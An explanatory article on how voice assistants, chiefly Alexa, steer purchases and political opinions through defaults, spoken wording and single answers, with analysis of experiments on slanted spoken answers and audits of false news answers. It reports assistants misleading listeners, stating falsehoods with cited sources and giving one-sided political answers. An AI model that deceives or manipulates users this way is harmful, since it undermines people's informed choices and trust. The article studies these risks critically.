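# How Voice Assistants Can Steer People's Choices Without Their Noticing

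## How a voice assistant works and where it can influence a choice

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests, answers aloud and can act for the user, such as by playing a song, dimming a lamp or placing an order. The best-known examples are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini. They run on phones, televisions, cars and smart speakers, which are loudspeakers with microphones and an internet connection. Amazon released its Echo smart speaker in November 2014 and let outside companies write voice apps for Alexa, called skills. Alexa had more than 30,000 skills by early 2018, according to Amazon's *How our scientists are making Alexa smarter*, an interview with Alexa's head scientist, Rohit Prasad. In May 2026 Amazon said Alexa+, the current version, reached hundreds of millions of devices.

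A person who types a question into a search engine gets a page of results and picks from it. A voice assistant usually gives one answer or takes one action. Prasad drew the same contrast, saying that Alexa acts for the user instead of returning "10 blue links". In *Browsing with Alexa*, Natale and Cooke (2020) attribute the smaller selection partly to the time it takes to read several answers aloud, and they point out that users cannot see how much has been left out. The people who design the assistant therefore do much of the choosing, and they can do it in ways that favour the user, the company or an advertiser.

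### One order, step by step

When a customer says, "Alexa, order more coffee pods," the request goes through eight steps before the pods ship. At each step, someone at Amazon has already made a decision that the customer cannot see.

The Echo first has to detect its wake word, here "Alexa", using a machine-learning model on the device. It starts sending sound to Amazon's computers only after the model finds a match. The designers choose how close the match must be. Requiring a closer match means the device starts recording less often when nobody called it, but people have to repeat themselves more.

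Speech recognition then turns the sound into text and works out when the woman has finished talking. Designers decide how long a pause counts as the end. If she says "order more coffee pods", thinks for a second and adds "the decaf ones", software with a short cut-off misses the second part. Designers also decide how the software chooses between two similar-sounding transcriptions, one of which may be a brand name. Natale and Cooke note that recognition is usually less reliable for people who are not speaking their mother tongue, so these errors affect them more.

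The next program converts the text into an intent, a structured statement of what the user wants (action: buy; item: coffee pods). Each skill registers the intents it can handle, along with sample phrases that help Alexa route the request, according to Salesforce's developer guide *Get Started with Alexa*. Routing also depends on the type of device and who is speaking. So the designers have decided which company's software gets the request. They have also decided whether "more" means the same pods as last time or more pods of any kind. Amazon chose the first meaning. When given an "order" command, Alexa searches the customer's past orders, according to Reviewed's consumer guide *Amazon's Alexa can make holiday shopping easier*.

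The assistant then contacts a shop through an API, a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. The choice of shop and the filters sent with the request limit what she can get. At the time of Reviewed's guide, Alexa could order only products eligible for Prime, Amazon's paid membership scheme. This ruled out a cheaper box from a seller outside the scheme before any comparison began.

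If her order history has no coffee pods, the software ranks the available products and picks one. Designers decide which factors count (price, ratings, delivery time, the company's margin, an advertiser's payment) and how much. The pick can differ from the product that the same company ranks first on a screen. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, sent 1,000 purchase requests to an Echo on Amazon's Indian marketplace and ran each search on the desktop website at the same moment, from the same account. In 68% of cases, the website ranked at least one product above the one Alexa had put in the cart. Alexa's pick was not necessarily worse, since the website's ranking is also Amazon's and is hardly neutral. But two shoppers who make the same request could get different products because one typed and the other spoke.

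The next step is the wording of the reply. In the exchanges that Dash and colleagues recorded, the reply gave a product name, a price, delivery details and usually a short reason, which was "Amazon's Choice" for 662 of the 1,000 requests and "a top result" for 251. The reply to a reorder request can be shorter. In an example from How-To Geek's *How to Enable, Disable, and PIN Protect Voice Purchasing*, Alexa says it found the item in the order history, gives the total and asks whether to order it. Whoever writes such a reply could also include whether the price has risen since the last order or whether a bigger box costs less per pod, but the example includes neither.

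Speech synthesis turns the sentence into spoken audio. Designers pick the voice and can adjust its prosody, which is its pitch, pace, loudness, rhythm and stress. For example, they can make the assistant say the brand slowly and the price quickly without changing the words.

Last, she confirms the purchase. In the reorder example, she answers yes or no. In the Indian audit, Alexa had already put the product in the cart, and the phrase "order it now" completed the purchase. A product already in the cart is a default, the option that takes effect unless the user asks for something else. Amazon lets customers tighten this step by requiring a four-digit code or restricting purchases to voices that the device recognises. Cancelling may be more awkward. Amazon's help page *Shopping with Alexa+* lists "Cancel my order" among the spoken commands, but Amazon's *Design the Product Recommendation* advises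 skill developers to send customers who want to cancel to the retail website.

Most of these decisions are unavoidable. Someone has to set the length of a pause, and a speaker that read out forty kinds of coffee pod would be useless. But together, these decisions narrow the woman's options from every coffee pod on sale to one box that she can accept or refuse at the final question.

### What a language model changes

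*Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief, describes how developers wrote the middle steps by hand for most of Alexa's history. They had to list the phrases users might say, and users had to remember formulas such as "Alexa, ask [skill name] to [do something]". Alexa+, which Amazon announced in February 2025, uses large language models to interpret requests, call APIs and word replies. These models are trained on large amounts of text and generate their replies.

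Instead of giving a command, the woman can now mention that she is nearly out of coffee and that her sister, who drinks decaf, is coming on Friday. In the blog's example, a user casually asks for rustic white picture frames of about 11 by 17, and Alexa+ turns the request into a structured search, refines it in conversation and completes the purchase. When a request is looser, the software has to fill in more of the order. Amazon says Alexa+ can string several API calls together, learns preferences both from what users ask it to remember and from patterns in their behaviour, and can operate a company's website where no API exists. Alexa+ therefore does more between one thing the user says and the next.

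The wording of replies changes most. Amazon acknowledges that language models often give different answers to the same question, and its system routes each request to one of several models, including its own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Designers still shape the replies through training and instructions, and Amazon lets users choose one of four personality styles (Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy). But there is no fixed script to inspect, so an outsider who wants to know how an assistant talks about coffee has to ask many times and study how the answers vary.

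A shopping assistant may also rank products differently from ordinary search. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* covers a 2026 study of 12,810 recommendations from Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's shopping assistant, in which 63.9% of the picks fell outside the top ten unpaid results for the matching search. The data are not specific to voice and come from a vendor that sells optimisation services. Amazon reports that customers complete purchases on the Echo Show, its speaker with a screen, at three times the rate of the original Alexa. This figure is hard to interpret without a base rate, and the people who took up Alexa+ early may have been keener shoppers anyway.

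### Persuasion, nudges, manipulation and deception

Some kinds of influence are harmless. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, sort influence by whether it is open or hidden. Persuasion, in their sense, means offering reasons that the other person can evaluate. "These pods cost two dollars less than your last ones" is persuasion, if it is true. Coercion means constraining people's choices until only one rational option remains. People usually know when somebody is persuading or coercing them.

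Manipulation, on this account, means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Suppose the company learns from the assistant's records that the woman agrees to almost anything late in the evening. It might then time an entirely truthful offer of a coffee subscription for half past ten.

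Deception is causing someone to believe something false, by words, omission or presentation. Susser and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. An assistant that says "this is the last box at this price" when the warehouse is full is clearly deceiving the listener. The phrase "a top result" is less clear-cut. In a survey of 100 people by Dash and colleagues, 62% took it to mean the first result, but only about 19% of the products that Alexa described this way came first on the website. The phrase can therefore mislead listeners whether or not anyone at Amazon intended it to.

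The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "nudge" for a change to the setting of a choice that is meant to influence the outcome. An assistant nudges when it names the compostable pods first but leaves all the others available. Susser and colleagues judge whether a nudge is manipulative by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a bias or corrects one. A nutrition label is not manipulative by this test. Placing healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria probably is, though they allow that the benefit may justify the method. Naming the compostable pods first seems more like the cafeteria placement than the nutrition label.

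A deceptive design pattern is an interface feature that leads users to act in the provider's interest over their own. In *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces*, Owens, Gunawan and colleagues (2022) found that a new user could join Amazon Prime by talking to an Echo Dot but had to go to the website to leave. They apply the term to bad design and technical limits as well as deliberate tricks, so it does not require intent, unlike manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it. The designer Harry Brignull coined the older name, "dark pattern", in 2010 and replaced it with "deceptive design" in 2022. Both names have critics. In *Listening to the Voices*, Mildner, Bartl and colleagues (2024) report the complaint that many such interfaces obstruct or coerce people without deceiving them. The Prime case is an example, since nobody tells the user anything false.

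The main dispute is over whether manipulation has to be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that it does not, and offers the guilt trip as a counterexample. If an assistant responds to a cancellation with "after all our mornings together?", the user can see what it is doing and may still give in. Susser and colleagues would call this an attempt at manipulation that failed to stay hidden. Klenk grants that hiddenness is useful to the theory, because without it, open influence that people go along with willingly seems not to be wrong, while open influence that they go along with unwillingly looks like coercion. He replaces hiddenness with carelessness, which means roughly that the manipulator wants the effect and does not care whether the target sees good reasons for it.

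On the hidden-influence account, the same sentence from a voice assistant manipulates a listener who misses the ploy but not one who sees through it and still gives in. A broader definition avoids this awkward result by treating manipulation as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving reasons. Whether people notice the influence is then a separate question that experiments can measure. Whether it harms them is also a separate, empirical question. Susser and colleagues locate the deeper damage in lost autonomy, but Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically.

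### Three senses of "unconscious choice"

"Unconscious" can mean that people do not notice the influence, do not notice they are making a choice, or do not know about the alternatives. Researchers need a different experiment to test each one.

Unnoticed influence is the sense closest to the one used by Susser and colleagues. The woman knows that she is choosing between two brands but doesn't notice that the voice emphasized one of them. An experimenter can randomly assign which brand people hear emphasized and compare what they pick. A difference between the groups would show that the emphasis affected their choices. To measure awareness, the experimenter can ask people afterwards why they chose as they did, first with an open question and then with a pointed one, and check whether the effect holds among those who never mention the emphasis. Their answers are unreliable because people forget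 and because a pointed question reveals what the experimenter is looking for. A stricter test would warn another group that something in the recording might sway them and pay them for naming it. This comes close to testing the condition that the person could not easily discover the influence. Some participants in the survey by Owens and colleagues seem to have missed the trick in the exchanges they rated, but that study did not measure any effect on choices.

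People can also make a choice without noticing it. When the woman said "order more", she settled the brand, perhaps without thinking about it. Amazon encourages such requests. In its example from May 2026, a cook who is running low on flour asks Alexa to reorder the usual brand. Customers of Alexa for Shopping can also schedule recurring additions to the cart or have Alexa buy a product when it reaches a target price. Someone who sets up a schedule makes a decision at the start, but by the sixth month it may no longer feel like one. An experiment could test whether people notice such choices by giving half the participants an assistant that silently repeats the last purchase and the other half one that asks "the same brand as before?". All participants would then list the decisions they made during the session. If the first group leaves out the brand, and many of its members switch when they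 can do so for free, they had made a choice without noticing and would have chosen differently if they had paid attention.

With unknown alternatives, the woman knows that she said yes but not what else was on offer. To test how much this matters, researchers could let people buy by voice, ask them how many other options they think there were, then show them the list and count how many change their choice. Dash and colleagues did something close to the last step. They took 30 requests for which Alexa's pick differed from the website's top result and showed 100 people both products, ten pairs each. In 73% of the 1,000 comparisons, people preferred the website's product. However, the participants were mostly young men, saw both products on a screen, spent no money and had not first accepted Alexa's pick by voice. The result suggests that the missing alternatives often mattered, but the study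 did not measure how many shoppers would have looked for them.

The three can occur together or separately. In the kitchen example, the person may not have considered the brand, and the assistant may not have mentioned a cheaper box or said the price clearly, all within ten seconds.

The woman can hear every word, but she lacks some fact about the words, whether that is why the assistant stressed the brand name, what "more" committed her to, or which products the reply left out. None of this requires subliminal messages, which are signals too faint or brief to perceive consciously. Susser and colleagues mention subliminal messaging only as the classic example for a rival theory, in which manipulation means bypassing a person's rational faculties.

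### Six properties of voice interfaces

Much of the above also applies to websites, but Owens and colleagues looked for what is specific to voice. They collected real and imagined examples of deceptive voice designs and identified six properties from them. The list is based on expert judgement, and they do not present it as complete.

- Several interfaces for one service. A company can take an order by voice and keep the details, or the cancellation, in an app or on a website.
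- Hard-to-discover commands. A screen has buttons and menus, while a speaker leaves the user to guess what to say.
- Presence in a shared room. Guests and children hear the device as well, and there is no equivalent of looking away.
- Unclear context. Alexa's built-in functions and other companies' skills often share one default voice, so users may not know whose software is collecting their answers.
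- Linearity in time. Speech arrives one word after another, and going back often means starting again, so people may put up with a result they did not want.
- Control of tone and volume. A designer can have the favoured option spoken loudly and clearly and the other one quietly or fast.

A screen weakens some of these influences. Since May 2026, owners of the larger Echo Show models have been able to browse Amazon's whole store on the device by voice and touch, with prices and reviews displayed. Someone standing at the screen can see the other coffee pods, but someone calling from across the kitchen still depends on what the assistant reads aloud.

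## How a single spoken answer can shift opinions

Voice assistants answer questions about news and politics much as they handle an order for coffee pods, by picking one result and reading it aloud. *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant* (Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, 2021) compares this to Google's "I'm feeling lucky" button, which skips the results page and opens the first link. A results page shows rival headlines, publishers' names and article dates, which people use to decide what to open. A listener gets this information only if the assistant reads it out. In the paper's 2019 tests, Alexa named no source in 60.4% of its answers to the news questions it had understood.

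A spoken answer also leaves the listener nothing to go back to. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, call such content ephemeral and point out that anyone can at least take a screenshot of an answer on a screen. Researchers have used Alexa's history logs to study how households use the device, so the paper's claim that speech leaves no trace goes too far. But outsiders, such as journalists or rival candidates, cannot search those logs to find out what Alexa told voters.

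A ready answer may also discourage people from looking further. Epstein and colleagues ran a search experiment with 421 people and showed about half of them a short answer in a box above the results. Those people opened 3.35 results on average, compared with 4.25 for the others.

### An experiment on a simulated Alexa

Epstein and colleagues use the term "answer bot effect" for the extent to which a device that gives simple answers can change people's opinions and behaviour. They measured it for spoken answers in an experiment with 1,138 eligible US voters recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The candidates were Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, who ran for prime minister of Australia in 2019. The researchers wanted people with no settled view of either candidate. Average familiarity, on a scale from 1 to 10, was only 1.14 for Morrison and 1.05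 for Shorten.

Participants first read a neutral biography of each candidate, about 120 words long. They rated both candidates, marked their voting preference on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5, and said which one they would vote for that day. Then they used a simulated Alexa called Dyslexa. They clicked on questions from a list of ten, and Dyslexa answered aloud. Afterwards they repeated the ratings and the voting questions.

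The researchers randomly assigned people to hear one, four or six answers, and within each group to hear a pro-Morrison, pro-Shorten or control version. One question was which candidate wanted a stronger relationship with the United States. In the pro-Morrison version, Dyslexa cited "recent media reports" that Morrison did, and added that Shorten wanted to keep increasing trade with Russia and China. The pro-Shorten version swapped the names.

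Two of the groups heard a "masked" version, in which the second answer favoured the other candidate to make the slant harder to notice. The results below are for the people who heard slanted answers, alongside the change in the matching control group. Vote manipulation power (VMP) is the proportional rise in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate.

| Answers heard | People | VMP | Change in control group | Mean on 11-point scale, before and after | Effect size (d) | Reported bias |
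|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 142 | 43.8% | 0.0% | 0.61 to 1.70 | 0.42 | 4.9% |
| Four | 153 | 59.5% | 6.6% | −0.01 to 2.41 | 0.93 | 23.5% |
| Four, one of them a mask | 156 | 59.2% | 2.7% | −0.10 to 1.38 | 0.52 | 5.1% |
| Six | 145 | 65.8% | 7.1% | 0.21 to 2.67 | 1.04 | 40.7% |
| Six, one of them a mask | 154 | 50.0% | 6.8% | 0.20 to 2.26 | 0.79 | 7.1% |

The effect size d is the shift on the 11-point scale, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. One answer therefore had a small to medium effect, and six had a large one. Each of the five shifts is very unlikely to be due to chance.

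In the control groups that heard four or six answers, half the answers favoured each candidate, and votes changed little. The 0.0% in the first row is less informative because each person in that control group also heard one slanted answer, which was equally likely to favour either candidate. Some of them may well have changed their minds, but shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

### What the VMP figure means

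If p people would vote for the favoured candidate before hearing the answers and p′ would do so afterwards, then:

VMP = (p′ − p) / p × 100

Suppose 100 listeners start out evenly split between two candidates. A VMP of 43.8% means the favoured candidate gains about 22 votes (0.438 × 50) and now leads by 72 to 28. About 22 listeners switched, and the lead is 44 votes because each switch adds one vote to the winner and takes one from the loser.

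VMP depends on how a group is split at the start, and real groups rarely split evenly. The published percentages and test statistics imply that 73 of the 142 people in the one-answer group chose the favoured candidate beforehand and 105 afterwards, a net gain of 22 or 23 per 100.

Because VMP depends on the starting number of votes, it produces absurd results in small groups. The eight people in the masked four-answer group who reported bias had a VMP of 300%, which corresponds to one vote before and four after. Epstein and colleagues flag the figure as questionable.

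VMP had already drawn criticism when Epstein used it to measure the effect of biased search rankings. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig reanalysed a 2015 study by Epstein and Robertson and objected that the measure combines shifts towards both candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. In that study's first experiment, one candidate went from 8 supporters to 22 in the group whose search results favoured her, a rise of 175%. The other went from 23 to 24 in the group whose results favoured him, a rise of 4%. The VMP for the two groups together was 48%.

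Combining the groups does not inflate the result, because the result is a weighted average of the two rises. But it does hide how much the rises can differ, and the main results for the simulated Alexa also combine the two candidates. Zweig's stronger objection is that Epstein and Robertson described VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. With an even split, that description doubles the true share.

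She also looked at the part of the 2015 study done in India just before a real election, with candidates the participants knew. The VMP there was 10.6%, and 2% to 4% of all participants moved to the favoured candidate, depending on the candidate. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, mention the criticism of VMP but note that the criticism had not been peer reviewed. They add that their earlier studies may have understated the effect because people saw biased content only once. This does not address her point about the arithmetic.

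The choice of measure matters most when experimental results are used to estimate effects on real elections. Epstein and colleagues take a VMP of 39% from an experiment with on-screen answers and apply it to a US election with 150 million voters. If 10% of voters are undecided and rely on single answers from computers, and all those answers favour the same candidate, 0.10 × 0.39 × 0.5 × 150 million gives about 2.9 million switched votes. The multiplication is correct, but the estimate assumes that American voters would respond to their own presidential candidates as participants did to two Australian candidates they had barely heard of, and that the effect would last until they voted.

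### Masking and noticing

After one answer, 7 of 142 people reported bias, though some of the other 135 may have noticed it too. Epstein and colleagues asked only whether anything had "bothered" participants, then looked for signs of perceived bias in what they typed. This avoids a leading question, but it would not count someone who noticed the slant and was not bothered by it. Bias is also harder to notice after only one answer, because a slant shows most clearly as a pattern across several.

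When none of the six answers was contrary to the rest, 40.7% of participants reported noticing a pattern. Replacing one of the six with a contrary answer lowered this to 7.1%. How much the contrary answer weakened persuasion depends on the measure. It barely reduced vote manipulation power (VMP) with four answers but reduced it considerably with six. On the 11-point scale, it reduced the shift in opinion by about 39% with four answers and 16% with six. The effect on vote counts was more consistent, with the net gain falling from 31 to 27 votes per 100 with four answers and from 34 to 27 with six.

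These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Epstein and colleagues that the answer bot effect is "impossible to counteract". A single opposing answer weakened it, and balanced answers left votes nearly unchanged. Epstein and colleagues worry that nobody outside the company can insert the opposing answer, which is a fair concern about the device itself. But voters can also hear opposing views from other people and other media, which participants had no chance to do in the experiment.

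It is unclear whether noticing the slant protects people. Among those who heard four unmasked answers, the VMP was 21.7% for people who reported bias and 75.0% for those who did not. Epstein and colleagues conclude that detecting bias erodes trust in spoken answers, unlike in search results, where people who spot a slant tend to move further towards it. Their six-answer group does not fit this conclusion well, since the 59 people who reported bias had a VMP of 63.3%, almost the same as the 67.4% among the rest. People also chose whether to report bias, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to noticing it.

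### Repeated answers and several platforms

Epstein and colleagues tested repeated exposure on three simulators, and the largest figures came from the simulated Alexa. In March 2024, 477 Americans who knew almost nothing about Morrison and Shorten picked two questions from a list of five and heard the answers in Alexa's original voice. They answered the voting questions, then repeated the procedure twice with new questions. VMP was 72.1% after the first round, 91.2% after the second and 98.6% after the third. By the end, 19.8% of the people who heard slanted answers had reported bias.

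A VMP of 98.6% means that the number of people supporting the favoured candidate rose by 98.6%, not that 98.6% of people voted for that candidate. The head counts that fit the published statistics are 147 of 318 people (46%) before the first round, then 253 (80%), 281 (88%) and finally 292 (92%). Most of this very large change came from the first two answers, and later rounds had fewer people left to win over.

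In 2022, the same number of unmasked answers, six, had produced a much lower VMP of 65.8%. The final levels of support were closer, with 87% of the earlier group and 92% of the later group choosing the favoured candidate. The later group's VMP was higher partly because fewer of its members supported that candidate at the start (46% rather than 52%). The questions and recruitment also differed, and people in 2024 stated their vote four times instead of twice, so the studies cannot show which of these differences mattered.

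The other two simulators gave lower figures. On a simulated X, which showed negative news alerts about one candidate, VMP was 49.7% after one exposure, 61.8% after two and 69.1% after three. On a simulated Google, the figures were 14.3%, 20.2% and 22.6%. The Google experiment took place in May 2016 and used Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, whom participants rated at about 8 out of 10 for familiarity. Epstein and colleagues think this familiarity probably explains the lower Google figures, so the results don't show that Alexa is four times as persuasive as Google.

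Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025), in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, tested the effect of showing people content with the same slant in different forms. Each of the 536 participants used simulators of Alexa, X and Google in random order. The Alexa simulator gave a single spoken answer, the X simulator showed one negative alert among 30 posts, and the Google simulator ranked pages in favour of one candidate. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 42.4% after the first platform, 56.5% after the second and 66.7% after the third. None of these figures measures the effect of Alexa alone, because even the first combines people who began with the spoken answer, the search results or the posts.

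Only 20 of the 365 people who saw slanted content in that study (5.5%) reported any bias. They moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others, with a VMP of 100% after the third platform compared with 65.1%. Twenty people are too few to settle whether awareness helps or hurts, but the result does not support the idea that noticing a slant is enough to resist it.

### How much of the effect comes from the voice

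The experiments show that people who know nothing about two candidates will use what they are told about them. They would do the same with information from a leaflet. If an American hears that one candidate wants closer ties with the United States and the other prefers trade with Russia and China, they have a reason to prefer the first. Switching to that candidate is sensible if the information is true.

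The pro-Morrison and pro-Shorten answers used the same sentences with the names swapped, so at least one version of each policy contrast had to be false. The researchers had good reason to do this, because it kept the content equal for both candidates, but it means they measured the effect of invented facts, which is deception in the sense used above. A subtler assistant might mislead by selecting true facts or by putting the favourable ones first. The experiment did not test how well that would work.

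The experiment also had no group that read the same answers on a screen. The closest comparison is an earlier experiment in the same paper, where Epstein and colleagues showed 119 people a slanted answer box above a balanced list of search results. The VMP was 38.6%, not far below the 43.8% for one spoken answer. But that experiment used different candidates (Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott) and blunter wording, and people could read the web pages listed below the box. Any of these differences could explain the small gap, so the two experiments don't provide good evidence that hearing an answer persuades people more than reading it.

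Participants also clicked on questions rather than asking their own, and they gave their final answers minutes after hearing Dyslexa. Epstein and colleagues say their results don't show how long the shifts last. A preference created by a single sentence might be just as easy to reverse, and voters hear many other messages during a campaign. Repetition could make the effect last longer, but the repeated answers in the 2024 experiment all came in one sitting. The votes were also hypothetical, in a foreign election that was already over.

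All three papers come from the same organisation, the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology in California. The replications they cite by other researchers studied search results, not spoken answers. A more decisive test, preferably by another group, would give people the same sentences by voice and in text, use candidates from an election they can vote in, and ask them again a week later.

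### What real assistants answer

An assistant can only sway listeners in this way if its answers are slanted or false. Outsiders had a hard time checking Alexa's answers because it had no API for submitting questions. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos instead used a synthetic voice to question an Echo Plus in a quiet room. For two weeks in late 2019, they asked about each day's top 20 trending topics on Google in four ways, such as "what happened to" and "what is new with", for a total of 1,112 questions.

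Alexa responded to 92.1% of the questions and understood the topic in about three-quarters of those cases. When it understood the topic, 71.6% of its answers were relevant, and 99.4% of those were accurate. Overall, about half of the questions got a relevant and accurate answer. Most of the failures were useless rather than misleading. For example, Alexa talked about the cartoon sailor Popeye when asked what had happened at Popeyes, where a man had been killed in a dispute over a chicken sandwich.

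Alexa gave relevant responses to 41.0% of questions about politics and other matters of broad public importance, compared with 56.9% for sport, celebrities and entertainment. Questions phrased as "can you tell me about" got a relevant answer 80.1% of the time, but those phrased as "what is new" did so only 61.5% of the time. Two people who asked about the same event in different words could therefore get different information without knowing it. Wikipedia supplied 18.6% of the answers and news organisations just 1.4%. These results date from before Amazon rebuilt Alexa around language models.

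Naming a source can make a false answer more convincing, even though it is an obvious remedy. The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (2023) reported that Alexa, when asked about fraud in the 2020 US election, said the election had been stolen and cited the video site Rumble. A sceptical listener could have discounted Rumble, but a fact-checker is harder to discount. Full Fact (2024), a British fact-checking organisation, reported that Alexa had said a research facility in Alaska caused the Northern Lights and had cited Full Fact as the source.

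*Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (Full Fact, 2024) describes further tests. In one, Alexa said that the US Food and Drug Administration had found no evidence that the mpox virus exists. It attributed this to the Australian Associated Press, whose article had debunked the claim. Amazon explained that its software had taken the statements out of context from pages that quoted them to refute them, and it corrected the answers within about a day. Many of the answers in the tests were acceptable, and because Full Fact picked questions that seemed likely to cause trouble, the tests do not show how often such errors occur.

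Alexa+ did far better in a more recent audit. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) compared it with ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They tested each assistant on 20 false claims about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation, presenting every claim once each as a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request for a radio script that presented it as fact. Gemini Live repeated the false claim in 14 of 60 cases, ChatGPT Voice in 13 and Alexa+ in none.

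Most of these failures came from requests for a script, where users ask for falsehoods and are unlikely to be fooled by them, so the breakdown in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* is more useful here. On neutral questions, ChatGPT and Gemini each failed 5% of the time, or once in 20. On leading questions, ChatGPT failed 10% of the time and Gemini 20%. On script requests, ChatGPT failed 50% of the time and Gemini 45%. (Blachez and colleagues report these last two figures in both orders, but only this order matches their totals.) The leading questions deserve more attention than they usually get, because people who already half-believe a rumour tend to ask why it happened, not whether it did.

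Amazon attributes the result for Alexa+ to its safeguards and to agreements with news organisations, including the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. This is plausible, but Blachez and colleagues could not check it because none of the three companies fully discloses how its system works. The sample is also small, so an assistant that got one neutral question in ten wrong would have about a one-in-eight chance of answering all 20 correctly.

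Larger studies of chatbots are less reassuring, though they did not test voice assistants. TechRadar's *Think you can trust ChatGPT and Gemini to give you the news?* reports that journalists from 22 public media organizations reviewed more than 3,000 answers about the news and found a significant problem in 45% and outright inaccuracy in 20%. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, and that roughly a third of those who do have trouble telling what is true. Several of these chatbots can also talk, so some of these errors probably reach listeners.

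Besides making factual errors, an assistant can favour one side without saying anything false. The clearest real case is from September 2024, when videos with millions of views showed Alexa declining to give reasons to vote for Donald Trump, saying it could not promote a candidate, but offering several reasons to vote for Kamala Harris, as the television station KGW reported. This may have been an oversight. A source told Fox Business, in *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*, that Amazon had written manual overrides for Trump and Joe Biden but had not added one for Harris after she replaced Biden in the race.

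The same unnamed source said that, in the six weeks before the videos spread, users had asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for Harris 225 times. If those numbers are right, very few people had heard the one-sided answer from their own speakers. People who ask for reasons to vote for a candidate may also already lean toward that candidate. The videos showed the answer to far more people, alongside the refusal about Trump.

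## How defaults and the order of options steer shopping and viewing

When someone asks a voice assistant for batteries or a film, the assistant picks one, and the person only has to say "yes" to buy or play it. The assistant can steer this choice even if the person has no opinion about batteries and never forms one, whereas a slanted answer about a political candidate has to change someone's mind before it affects their vote.

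### From a catalogue to one offer

Shoppers leave more of the choice to a voice assistant when they name only a type of product than when they name a brand. Mari and Algesheimer (2021), in *The Role of Trusting Beliefs in Voice Assistants during Voice Shopping*, describe what Alexa does when it has no past order to repeat. It searches for a brand if the shopper names one. If she names only a category, such as shampoo, Alexa offers its top result and describes a second product only if she says no.

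Mari and Algesheimer compare this offer to a pre-ticked box on a website. Defaults also have large effects outside voice assistants. In a study Mari and Algesheimer cite, a third of Swedish retirement savers put all their money into the default fund, even though they had 456 funds to choose from and were encouraged to choose for themselves.

Assistants built on language models can name several products in one reply, but they still leave out most of the catalogue. *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026) cites research by Workflow Labs in which Amazon's shopping assistant cut a results page of roughly 50 products to about five recommendations.

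### Why saying no is harder by ear

A shopper using a screen can reject a product by looking at the next one, but by voice she has to say "no", listen to another name and price, and remember the first product in case it was better. *AI-Assisted Shopping on Voice Assistants* (Mari, Mandelli and Algesheimer, 2025) adds that she doesn't know how many products are left or how good they are, and has about eight seconds to respond. If each offer and reply took 12 seconds, she would need two minutes to hear ten products that a screen could show at once.

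In fifteen experiments reported in *Not-so Easy Listening*, Munz and Morwitz (2020) found that people had more trouble processing information when they heard it than when they read it, mainly because comparing options by ear strained their working memory more. Listeners chose recommended items more often than readers did. But they also put off the decision more often, so the difficulty doesn't always help the company making the recommendation.

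Some product facts are harder to use than others when shoppers hear them instead of reading them. In *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, Munz separates facts that make sense on their own from facts that need a comparison. A shopper understands "recommended" right away, but she can't tell whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary until she learns that another has 10,000. In one experiment, people read or heard how a multivitamin's ingredients compared with recommended benchmarks. Readers quickly saw whether the vitamin was better or worse, but listeners had trouble keeping the details straight and gave ratings closer to the middle of the scale.

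Another of these experiments simulated reordering snack bars that had become unavailable. Participants were offered a replacement with larger bars, better nutrition and better customer reviews. Most of those who read about the replacement accepted it, but those who heard about it were significantly less likely to, apparently because they struggled to compare the two products.

This probably makes past purchases a stronger default when people shop by voice. Shoppers who have trouble hearing that a new product is better than their usual one may also miss that their usual one has become poor value, though the experiment did not test this. In a follow-up test, listeners coped better when the offer directly stated the difference from their previous choice, such as "10 more grams of protein".

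### Recommendations that people hear

Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019), in *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, had 724 people choose among three options in various product categories. One option came with a recommendation, which people either heard, read in handwriting or read in type. They followed spoken recommendations more often than handwritten ones, with a coefficient of 1.103. If this comes from a logistic regression, as the form of the statistics suggests, hearing the recommendation roughly tripled the odds of following it. For example, if 40% of people followed a handwritten recommendation, about 67% would follow a spoken one. Participants rated the handwritten recommenders as more human than the spoken ones, so the voice's effect did not come from seeming more human.

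A later paper, *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (2023), reports the same pattern in five experiments with 6,103 people. The pattern held for human and automated voices, and for real and hypothetical choices. Part of the explanation was urgency, because spoken words disappear and listeners feel more need to decide.

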